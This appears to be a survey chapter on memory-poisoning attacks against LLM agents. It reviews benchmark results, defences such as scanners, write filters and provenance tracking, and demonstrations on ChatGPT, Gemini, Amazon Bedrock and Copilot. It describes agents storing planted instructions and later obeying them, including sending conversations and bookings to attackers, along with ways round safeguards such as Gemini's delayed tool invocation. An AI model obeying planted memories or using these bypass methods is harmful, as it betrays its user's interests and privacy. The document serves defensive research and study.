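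The benchmark has 155 trajectories, which are sequences of tasks from office work, travel, banking and team chat. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from a single domain. Another 31 mix all four domains and last between 5 and 60 sessions, and the remaining 31 repeat the mixed trajectories with a memory already full of harmless conversations. The attacker's goal depends on the domain, such as a small transfer in banking or a recommendation for a particular hotel in travel.

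The researchers compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model:

- A-MEM stores sessions as linked notes.
- Graphiti extracts a graph of people, things and the relations between them.
- Letta, from the company of that name, keeps a block of core memory always in context and searches the rest.
- Mem0 extracts short facts.
- Memora links extracted facts to fuller records of the sessions they came from.

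Four of the study's measures track the planted text from storage to action. Storage is the share of runs in which a judge model finds the text in memory after the session that contained it, whether word for word, reworded or in part. Retrieval is the share of all later sessions in which the memory system returns at least one item containing the text. The share of later tasks affected is the proportion in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of trajectories affected is the proportion of runs in which it does so at least once. The last three measures exclude the session with the original poisoned result.

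The next table gives the results for the 93 single-domain trajectories as percentages. The first number in each cell is for plain planted text, and the second is for text the researchers optimised for that memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 93.4 | 21.0 / 44.0 | 45.7 / 71.0 |
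| Graphiti | 98.4 / 100 | 33.4 / 30.6 | 7.8 / 9.3 | 24.7 / 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 / 95.7 | 64.9 / 72.2 | 15.3 / 46.3 | 16.7 / 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 / 77.4 | 56.7 / 71.7 | 7.9 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 / 98.9 | 86.2 / 92.8 | 20.4 / 29.8 | 38.7 / 66.7 |

Four of the systems stored the planted text almost every time, so storage is a poor guide to what happened next. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti stored the text exactly, but its search returns facts about relations, and those facts left the instruction out. Memora can attach the full record of a session to a harmless fact from that session, so planted text may reappear even when the search doesn't find it.

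Optimised text did more damage mainly because the agent obeyed it more often, and less because memory kept it better. In Letta, optimising the text raised retrieval from 65% to 72% of later sessions, and raised the share of those retrievals that led to the attacker's action from 24% to 64%. How often the agent obeyed also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the optimised text in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them.

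Letta's last two columns are almost equal, at 15.3% of tasks and 16.7% of trajectories. If the affected tasks were scattered evenly, they would touch far more than 16.7% of trajectories. In the runs where the plain text had an effect, the agent must therefore have acted on it in nearly every later task. A core memory that is always in context would produce this pattern, because the agent sees the text in every task for as long as it is stored. With A-MEM, the effects were more intermittent and spread over many more runs.

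### Original entries and copies

For every later session that retrieved planted text, the researchers also traced its source. They call it persistence when the text comes from an entry written in the poisoned session, and propagation when it comes from an entry the system created or rewrote later. Both can happen in one session, so the percentages below separate sessions with only persistence, only propagation, or both, again for plain and then optimised text.

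| Memory system | Original entries only | Later entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3 / 37.2 | 8.0 / 13.3 | 31.7 / 49.6 |
| Graphiti | 81.9 / 62.7 | 5.5 / 17.5 | 12.7 / 19.8 |
| Letta | 77.3 / 46.5 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 21.0 / 52.9 |
| Mem0 | 78.1 / 53.9 | 0.9 / 4.3 | 21.0 / 41.7 |
| Memora | 62.4 / 47.7 | 6.6 / 12.5 | 31.1 / 39.8 |

Planted instructions spread in all five systems, even when nobody had optimised their text to do so. Of the sessions that retrieved an unoptimised instruction, between 18% and 40% retrieved at least one later copy, compared with 37% to 63% for optimised text. These sessions usually retrieved the original entry too, so in these runs the copies mostly reinforced it instead of replacing it.

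The researchers suggest that an agent is more likely to follow an instruction that appears in several entries because it looks like an established requirement. The optimised runs had both more copies and more obedience, which fits this idea. But an agent that obeys more often also writes more records of having obeyed, so it is unclear from the figures which caused the other.

### The effect of distance

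In the mixed-domain trajectories, the planted text affected a smaller share of tasks in four of the five systems after more than 30 sessions than it did in the first ten. Retrieval of the text mostly fell too. The exception was Letta, whose agent acted on the text in about 15% of tasks regardless of how many sessions had passed, and kept retrieving it in more than half of sessions.

The evidence for the longest distances is limited, because only six of the 31 mixed sequences continue for more than 30 sessions after the planting, and only one has 60 sessions. Each sequence ran with four attack goals, which adds runs but not new sequences of tasks. The sessions followed one another directly, so the study measures distance in completed tasks, not days.

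Relevance mattered more than distance. Memora's agent acted on the planted text in 24% of later tasks from the domain the attacker had targeted, but in only 3% of tasks from other domains. The rates were 38% and 6% for Letta, and 11% and 0% for Graphiti. In the shopper's case, months of travel bookings and letters may weaken the Alder note less than they appear to, because those tasks had little to do with the note.

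In a smaller experiment, *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested how well planted rules lasted over the first few interactions. The rules made Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, leak information during four kinds of office task. Each agent received zero, one, three or five harmless question-answering tasks before the rule was tested. Some rules barely weakened. Claude Code followed its rule about calendar events in 96.7% of trials at first and 93.3% after five interactions. Others faded quickly. Over the same five interactions, the rate fell from 86.7% to 50.0% for Claude Code's rule about forms and from 36.7% to 10.0% for OpenClaw's rule about email.

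The rates that Huang and colleagues report seem to decline modestly, although the researchers conclude that there is no consistent decline because several rates went up and down along the way. After five interactions, all eight combinations of agent and task were below their starting rates, and the average had fallen from about 80% to 67%. Judging by the steps between percentages, each rate is based on 30 trials, so any single small change could be chance, but a fall in all eight probably isn't.

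### When memory is already full

An agent with an empty memory is unusually easy to influence because no other memories compete with the planted text. *MemoryDojo* tests the more realistic case by loading each memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation (roughly 500 messages) before the mixed-domain tasks begin. Each cell in this table gives the percentage without this history, then the percentage with it.

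| Memory system | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 / 38.0 | 8.2 / 4.7 | 46.8 / 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 / 5.3 | 2.7 / 1.5 | 25.0 / 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 / 7.9 | 14.3 / 0 | 37.9 / 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 / 19.4 | 6.4 / 2.6 | 32.3 / 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 / 44.2 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 60.5 / 45.2 |

The history hardly affected whether the agents stored the planted text, so its effect came later. In A-MEM and Memora, it crowded the planted text out of the search results. When a search did return the text, the agents acted on it about as often as before, in roughly 12% of cases.

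Letta went from the most affected system, measured by tasks, to showing no effect. The researchers suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core block and how it summarises new material. Another of their experiments supports this. When they planted optimised text halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% for Letta but rose from 21.0% to 25.0% for Mem0. The same design can therefore retain a planted instruction for the longest or the shortest time, depending on whether the instruction arrives before the core memory fills up.

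Memora's low rate per task still left 45% of trajectories affected at least once. The mixed sequences have about 21 later tasks on average, and if each task carried an independent 5.3% chance, the share of trajectories affected would be

1 − (1 − 0.053)^21 ≈ 0.68.

That calculation treats every trajectory as average in length, but some have 4 later tasks and one has 59. Using the actual lengths lowers the prediction to about 59%, or 73 of the 124 runs, compared with the 56 runs in which the agent was affected.

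The shortfall suggests that hits cluster in certain runs, and the affected runs averaged about two and a half hits each. Variation between tasks can't explain the shortfall, because mixing risky and safe tasks within a run would make at least one hit more likely at the same average rate. More likely, the planted text was active in some runs and inert in others, or acting on it once made the agent more likely to do so again. At a rate of 5.3%, someone who uses such an agent could plausibly see either no hits or several.

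### MINJA and a harder retest

The lesson about empty memories also applies to MINJA, one of the best-known attacks in the field. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker's questions lead the agent to save misleading records of its own reasoning. When another user later asks about a particular patient, drug or product, the agent may answer about a different one.

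In tests on medical, shopping and general question-answering agents, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a planted record, and 76.8% of later test questions triggered the misleading reasoning. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the memories began empty or with four harmless records and the attacker sent 10 to 15 questions for each target among 30 to 50 harmless ones.

Dong and colleagues tested how the attack's success changes as harmless records accumulate, and the results varied by dataset. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shopping agent. They suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and similar from patient to patient, so harmless records look as relevant as the planted ones.

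Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, retested the MINJA attack on a medical agent whose memory already held six correct entries. Four were general health queries, and two were correctly answered questions about the patient the attacker was targeting. Compared with an empty memory, the six entries reduced the attack's success rate from 62% to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B.

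Success rose again when the agent retrieved more memories for each question. In these trials the attacker sent four questions, and the rates were:

| Memories retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six earlier memories and four planted ones make ten, so the last row covers roughly the whole store, and the planted records no longer had to outrank the others to be retrieved. Both models still followed the planted records much less often than with an empty memory. Correct examples therefore seem both to displace planted records from the search results and to give the model a better pattern to follow when it sees both kinds.

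Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack in this way. Their experiment supports this only narrowly, because it tested 50 wordings of the attack but only one pair of patients and one question. The agent also ranked memories by how few characters separate two texts, not by meaning. The shopping result from Dong and colleagues suggests that the number of records may matter less than having correct records on the same subject. If a shopper's assistant has already stored which kettles she likes, she has some protection from the Alder note, but if she has never discussed kettles, the planted note may be the most relevant thing in the assistant's memory.

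## Blocking and deleting planted memories

Correct memories on the same subject protect a shopper only by chance, so developers have also built deliberate defences. These can act when the agent opens the page, saves a note, or recalls it, or just before the agent takes a consequential action. If a planted note gets past all of these defences, someone has to find and delete it.

### Scanning pages before the agent reads them

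A scanner checks a page before the agent reads it, and removes or reports anything that looks like a planted instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four scanners built for ordinary prompt injection on memory-poisoning cases. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, caught 67.7% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Another, DataFilter, caught 23% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 53% of clean ones.

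Since most pages are clean, even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms. If one page in 1,000 were poisoned, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for every planted text it caught.

Scanners do worst on text that contains no command. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with explicit signals but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found a wider gap with hostile emails and calendar invitations. GPT-5.4-mini, using PromptArmor's method, detected 85% of attacks worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as polite requests or false facts. A page that only describes its reader as a loyal Alder customer would probably get past a scanner.

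The scanner in *Hidden in Memory* did better. Its best version scored above 0.96 at locating the planted passage, but the attack in that study includes an explicit request to save something. The paper also tested activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95, so a randomly chosen poisoned document would outscore a randomly chosen clean one more than 95% of the time.

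Only someone with access to a model's internal representations can use such a probe. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another until the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' representations, which raised its AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

### Warnings and markings in the prompt

Developers can also instruct the model not to save what outside text tells it to save. *Hidden in Memory* compared four ways of doing this:

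- A simple warning in the system prompt.
- An optimised prompt, in which an automated search refined the warning against attacks.
- Marking, which puts tags around outside content and adds a strict reminder not to form memories from it.
- The simple warning and marking together.

The researchers then adapted their attack by rerunning its automated search with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the percentage of false behaviour memories that each model stored when it wrote its own memory, first for the original attack and then for the adapted one.

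| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Optimised prompt | Marking | Warning and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
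| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek's adapted rate under the optimised prompt.)

The simple warning stopped the attack completely on Gemini but did almost nothing on GPT-5.4. On Kimi, the optimised prompt worked well against the original attack but not the modified one, while marking worked well against both. If a developer used the best of the four defences for each model, at most 3.4% of the false memories would get through on any model except DeepSeek, where the lowest rate is 25.2%.

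An attacker with more time could probably raise these rates. In several cells the adapted attack did worse than the original, which suggests the search didn't reliably find the strongest attack against each defence.

The researchers also found that assistants still saved things at high rates when users directly asked them to, under both the simple warning and the optimised prompt. They didn't run this check for marking. The check covered only direct requests, which are the easiest case, so an assistant that also picks up preferences from conversation could become less useful and still pass.

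### Restricting what the agent may save

A write filter checks each proposed memory before it enters the store. Torres and colleagues built three filters, each stricter than the last, and tested them on five memory systems in a simulated office. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted texts and later acted on about 60%.

In the middle version, a language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 for its future utility (u), the reliability of its information (r), how instruction-like it is (t) and how trustworthy its origin is (o). The filter then computes

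usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r,
vulnerability = t × (1 − o),

and admits the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1, so one from an untrusted email, with o = 0.2, scores 0.8 and fails. But a preference has t = 0.5, so its vulnerability can never exceed 0.5, even if its origin is completely unknown. The filter could reject the Alder note only for not being useful. Contact details have t = 0.1, although the study's own main example of an attack is a false change to a colleague's email address. This version still let in at least 70% of planted texts on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

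The strictest version uses a seven-item checklist and rejects anything that scores badly on potential for harm. A second model then looks for signs that the planted text has manipulated the first. These checks reduced the share of planted memories stored to an average of 15% on three of the models, but the small Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. With a second screen at recall, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three stronger models, and 20% did on Llama. In the memory system reported in most detail, the defence only slightly reduced how well answers matched the reference answers. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence.

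Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found that the same filter behaved very differently on two models. The filter gives each proposed memory a trust score, based partly on the model's own judgement, and lowers the score as the memory ages. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed memories, including good ones, so the agent stored no poisoned memories but learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned. A later check against the usual trust threshold would have removed none of them. The scoring also compared answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital system wouldn't have.

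### Records that are harmless on their own

A write filter normally checks one proposed memory at a time. Suppose an assistant stores three notes about a shopper: she is replacing her kitchen appliances, she likes matching sets, and her toaster is made by Alder. None of the notes contains an instruction to recommend Alder kettles, but an assistant that recalls all three will probably recommend one. If the note about the toaster is false, little in it would cause the filter to reject it.

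In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack and two others: single records that are openly harmful, and records that affect the agent only when a particular task comes up later, such as a monthly report. They ran their benchmark of 1,227 cases on ten models with 12 defences. The table shows how often the planted records changed the agent's answer, in per cent, and how accurate the agent was without planted records.

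| Defence | One harmful record | Several records combined | Later condition | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Language-model judge before saving | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Ranking by source reliability at recall | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Sanitisation from Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 93.0 |
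| Several defences together | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

The consistency check prevented about 90% of the corruption from single harmful records, but only 56% from combined records and 64% from records with a later condition. When the agent recalled every part of a combined attack despite the filter, the attack caused the wrong answer 83.6% of the time. Ranking by source reliability was the best single defence against combined records, probably because it needs to keep only one part out of the agent's context.

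Gao and colleagues describe both weaknesses as structural. That seems right for combined records, because no single record is harmful. But when a record contains an instruction for the agent to follow when it writes a monthly report, the condition is in plain text, and a good enough filter could object to it immediately. The language-model judge reduced that category to about the same level as the combined attacks, so the filter's judgement accounts for some of the problem.

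### Recording where a memory came from

The software can record where a memory came from (its provenance) and limit what memories from outside sources can do, rather than judging memories by their content. Motwani (2026) tested this in *Ask, Forget, Repair* on six current models acting as an office assistant for 60 sessions. The planted items were standing instructions or false details about invented companies, such as a new bank account for a supplier.

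Each model ran in three setups: with no defence, with labels marking memories from outside documents as untrusted, and with rules that the software enforced using those labels. Under the rules, an untrusted memory could not trigger a payment or a data transfer unless the user confirmed it. In separate runs without planted items, Motwani measured how many requests the assistant completed correctly without involving the user. All figures are percentages.

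| Model | Wrong action: no defence | Wrong action: labels | Wrong action: rules | Completed alone: no defence | Completed alone: labels | Completed alone: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
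| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

When a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted memories were available for payments and similar actions, Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did. A company that relies on labels alone could therefore lose its protection when it switches models.

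The rules covered only payments and sending data, so they would not stop a biased comparison of kettles. When the task was only to prepare a draft, Sonnet used memories labelled as untrusted in 74 of 156 cases and GPT-6.1 Terra in 107 of 114. The planted texts were also simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence.

Source labels have to survive when an agent summarises what it has read. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can condense outside text into a memory that keeps the attacker's trigger but loses any sign of its source. With summaries written by Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of synthetic cases. The study's defence keeps the origin in a platform-maintained record, so rewording the memory doesn't change what it may authorise.

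The software can also wrongly mark a user's own answers as untrusted. In Motwani's labels-only runs, it merged entries on the same topic and gave the merged entry the lowest trust level among them. A user's answer could therefore lose its trusted status, and the assistant would ask for it again. Of 130 questions Sonnet asked the user, 55 were about something the user had already supplied. The enforced rules stopped this repetition by keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate.

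*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps a more detailed record that signs each entry and estimates how much each earlier memory influenced it. The agent can still recall outside material, but the software blocks a sensitive action if the memory behind it derives from an outside source. This reduced attack success to zero on three sets of tests designed to isolate the mechanism. The guarantee holds only if every link in the chain of memories stays above an influence threshold, so badly underestimating one link could hide the source.

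### Checking at recall and asking the user

A check at recall can catch an entry that the write filter missed, but it runs far more often. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four defences on ordinary conversations, with no attacker. One defence used a model to judge whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of a sample of 50 dropped memories found only two whose content justified dropping them.

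The check didn't measurably reduce the agent's accuracy, which changed by +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), but it used 3% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). Most of the dropped memories may have been irrelevant to the question. Bhowmik found that a provenance check used no extra tokens, but every message in the test counted as the user's own, so the check had nothing to block.

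Motwani's runs give a better idea of how often the user would have to step in. The assistant needed one exchange with the user before it could act on each of the 15 legitimate details from outside documents. Each run had 105 requests, so about 14% needed the user and every model completed the other 86% alone. After the exchange, the software stored the detail as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, and an assistant that pays the same suppliers every month would ask less often over time.

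Confirmation also depends on how carefully the user checks. On Llama, 4.7% of the planted items succeeded when Motwani's simulated user approved one in ten false details, and 15.3% succeeded when it approved five in ten. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might look it up in the same email that contained the false answer.

### Finding the entry and whatever came from it

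If the shopper notices that her assistant keeps suggesting Alder, she or the company can remove the cause only by finding the original note and any summary, skill or later note that the assistant derived from it. A search for "Alder" may miss reworded copies. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, also describes this problem.

Planted memories are much easier to delete when the software records where its memories came from. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item and had the software delete whatever came from those documents. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the saved planted items remained, depending on the model, compared with none when the software had them. But the records applied to a whole session at a time, so good notes from the same session would also have been deleted, and Motwani didn't count those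 losses.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did include such losses. In this benchmark, an agent with a poisoned memory gets a general request to repair it, without being told which entry was planted. The repair counts only if the planted meaning is gone and every required good memory remains. Repair succeeded in 56.1% of poisoned cases across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed the rate by up to 41 percentage points.

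The benchmark starts each repair from a copy of the memory made just after the entry was planted. Repair could be harder in real use, where the agent may have already acted on the entry in later tasks and written new entries based on it.

Restoring the whole memory to a version saved before the note was planted avoids the search and removes the note and everything derived from it. It also removes everything useful the assistant has learned since, and someone has to know when the planting happened. Other agents that share the memory or have copied the note need the same repair. Restoring a backup made between the planting and the repair will bring the note back. A ChatGPT user would also have to check every place that OpenAI lists for ordinary deletion.

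### Entries marked invalid but still in use

Some memory systems mark outdated entries as revoked but keep them as a history to consult. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still used such entries. They gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked a question whose answer depended on which policy was used.

Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and Mem0 did so when set to include expired entries. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement every time, and agents followed it in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was old. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent saw them reduced it to zero.

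Correcting an assistant in conversation is even less reliable. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, without marking the old policy themselves, Zep recorded the revocation in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and the other three systems in none. So if the shopper just tells her assistant that she has no favourite brand, the old note may stay active beside the new one. Most of the test entries were an organisation's own old rules, but one was a stored command like those attackers plant.

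Shen and colleagues built a guard that also looks for contradictions between retrieved entries and withholds the older entry. It helped in some cases where no revocation mark existed, but it also withheld valid entries, including 8 of 25 in one configuration.

### Testing whether a deletion worked

Deleting the right entry usually works. When planted records had corrupted an answer, Gao and colleagues removed those records from what the agent recalled and reran the request. The answer became clean in 95.7% of cases with a single harmful record, 88.9% with combined records and 92.2% with a later condition.

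An agent's report that it has deleted a memory isn't good evidence that the memory is gone. Chen and colleagues judge a repair by comparing the memory store before and after, and ignore what the agent claims. Asking the agent again adds little, because Shen and colleagues found that another query to the same store isn't an independent check.

The remaining test is to give the assistant new tasks and watch what it does, but a few normal results are weak evidence that the planted note is gone. If a surviving copy affected 5% of related tasks, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in ten independent tasks would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 59 tasks. The tasks would also have to concern kettles or something similar, because planted notes seldom affect unrelated work.

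## Memory poisoning in deployed products

Most of the experiments described so far used agents that researchers had set up for the purpose. By early December 2026, researchers had also demonstrated memory poisoning on several major products by attacking their own accounts or agents. Microsoft had found 50 promotional prompts, planted for real users to encounter, that were written to get into assistants' memories. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which a planted memory harmed a user.

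### Early demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI in May 2024 that outside content could make ChatGPT save false memories. His post on the finding, *ChatGPT*, covers three sources of such content: a file in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. The user only had to refer to the Google Drive file in a conversation. ChatGPT saved each planted statement as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation.

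Web pages worked less well. ChatGPT read the hostile page but at first saved nothing, and Rehberger's later attempts succeeded only some of the time. He suspected that OpenAI had quietly added protection to browsing but not to images or connected files. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. He criticised that decision because false memories affect all of a user's later conversations. ChatGPT showed a notice whenever its memory changed, so an attentive user could have opened the new entry and deleted it.

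That September he published a more serious attack, on ChatGPT's Mac app, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user had ChatGPT read a hostile website, ChatGPT saved an instruction to send conversations to the attacker. The app supplied saved memories to every new chat, so it kept sending the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies in later conversations.

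OpenAI released an update that blocked the route used to send the data out, but websites could still write to memory. Users who already had the instruction in memory presumably kept it after updating, though it could no longer send data that way. Rehberger had reported the underlying leak in April 2023, and OpenAI had partly fixed it in the web version that December, but the Mac app came out in 2024 with the same flaw. Memory made the flaw worse because a leak that used to end with the conversation could now continue until someone deleted the memory entry.

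Rehberger gives no success rate for either attack. A change in July 2024 stopped his planted text for the Mac app from working until he found a way around it, so a demonstration may show only how a product behaved at the time. The website tests in *Hidden in Memory* are better evidence that the weakness still existed in 2026.

Google's Gemini normally refused to use its memory tool while handling outside content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a way around this. The user uploaded a document containing planted instructions, asked for a summary and then answered a follow-up question. Gemini treated the answer as permission and saved false details about the user, including a wrong age, which it later repeated when asked. The post doesn't say whether this was in a new conversation.

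Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low and left open whether it would change the product. Like ChatGPT, Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something.

### A travel assistant that leaked bookings

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, examines Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service that companies use to build their own agents. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including several that the post recommends. Unit 42's researchers used the service to build a travel assistant with Amazon's standard prompts and memory switched on. The assistant had no real customers.

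The user in the demonstration had to give the assistant a link to a hostile page. The assistant answered the user's question about the page normally, because the planted text targeted a later step, in which a model summarises the finished session. The summary included the attacker's instruction, which therefore entered memory by the compaction route. Bedrock adds these summaries to the agent's instructions in every new session, and developers can keep them for up to 365 days.

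When the user returned to book a trip, the assistant booked it and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server, with no sign of this in the conversation. The post sets this conversation several days after the first, but gives no success rate or measurement of how long the instruction lasted.

Amazon reviewed the work before publication and argued that customers can easily prevent such attacks by switching on Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that the researchers had left off. Unit 42 agreed that this filter and an optional check on incoming requests can stop the attack it demonstrated. It regarded the weakness as a general problem of language models rather than a flaw in Bedrock, and its post mentions no change to the service. The post also doesn't report a test with the protections on or estimate how many companies run agents with memory but without the filter.

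### Promotional instructions on the open web

The best evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft's Defender security researchers. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that they had examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts written to get a company into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. A typical prompt was an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive contained whole passages of advertising.

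These were ordinary businesses, one of them a security vendor, and they had the same aim as the seller of Alder kettles but used a different method. A company would put a button on its web page, or a link in an email, offering to summarise an article with AI. One click opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asked the assistant to summarise the article and also to save the memory.

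The assistant therefore received the instruction as a message from its user. Defences that mark web pages as untrusted or restrict memories from outside sources would probably not detect it. Free tools make such buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise them as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

Microsoft counted prompts, not stored memories. The only stored memory it shows comes from a fictional website that the researchers used to illustrate the technique. Microsoft notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it doesn't say how many people clicked the links or later received a biased answer, so the number of successes is unknown. Its count of attempts is probably too low, because a search of email would miss many buttons that exist only on websites.

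Microsoft called the technique widespread, and it sells the Defender products that it suggests for finding these links. A total of 31 companies is thin support for "widespread", though it does show that real businesses were trying this. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, misstates the number of companies as over 50, probably because the number of prompts was mistaken for the number of companies.

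Microsoft had already added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce the reported behaviour. In a June post, Microsoft (2026) described the Microsoft 365 Copilot protections in more detail, drawing on cases reported by Rehberger and two other researchers, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. The software looks for planted instructions in text before saving it. When Copilot explicitly requests to save something, the software also compares the request with what the user wanted.

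Copilot also records memory updates in the customer's audit log, so security staff can see that a memory has changed. Microsoft says it aims to provide full tracing from the source document to the memory to the answers it influenced. The post gives no figures for how many attacks the checks catch or how many good memories they block.

### Malicious software packages

In May 2026 the security company Socket reported a campaign called TrapDoor, which spread through public collections of code that programmers add to their own software. According to The Hacker News (2026), the campaign included more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions across three of these collections, and the earliest activity was on 22 May. The packages contained code to steal passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from developers who installed them. Socket sells tools for detecting such packages.

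The campaign reportedly also modified files that AI agents keep between sessions. Such a file can work like a poisoned memory if the agent reads it at the start of each task, and removing the package wouldn't necessarily restore the file. But the victim had to install software, which is a bigger step than letting an agent read a web page. Installed code can also change a file directly, without a model saving anything to it.

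The package counts measure how much the attackers published. They don't show how many agents read an altered file or whether any agent followed a planted instruction in a later session. It is also unclear whether any maker of coding agents changed its product in response.

### Personal agents in autumn 2026

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, visits websites, uses its owner's connected accounts and can make purchases. On 20 November the security research group NebuSec published an attack in which a web page gave outsiders access to Muse's memory. It was the closest case that autumn to the kettle example. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted"), the researchers had Muse open a hostile website and export its contents, and a flaw in the agent's browser let the site run its own code in the agent's working environment.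 From there they could alter Muse's saved memories and chat history. They could also send both to an outside server, bypassing a system that should have asked the owner for permission.

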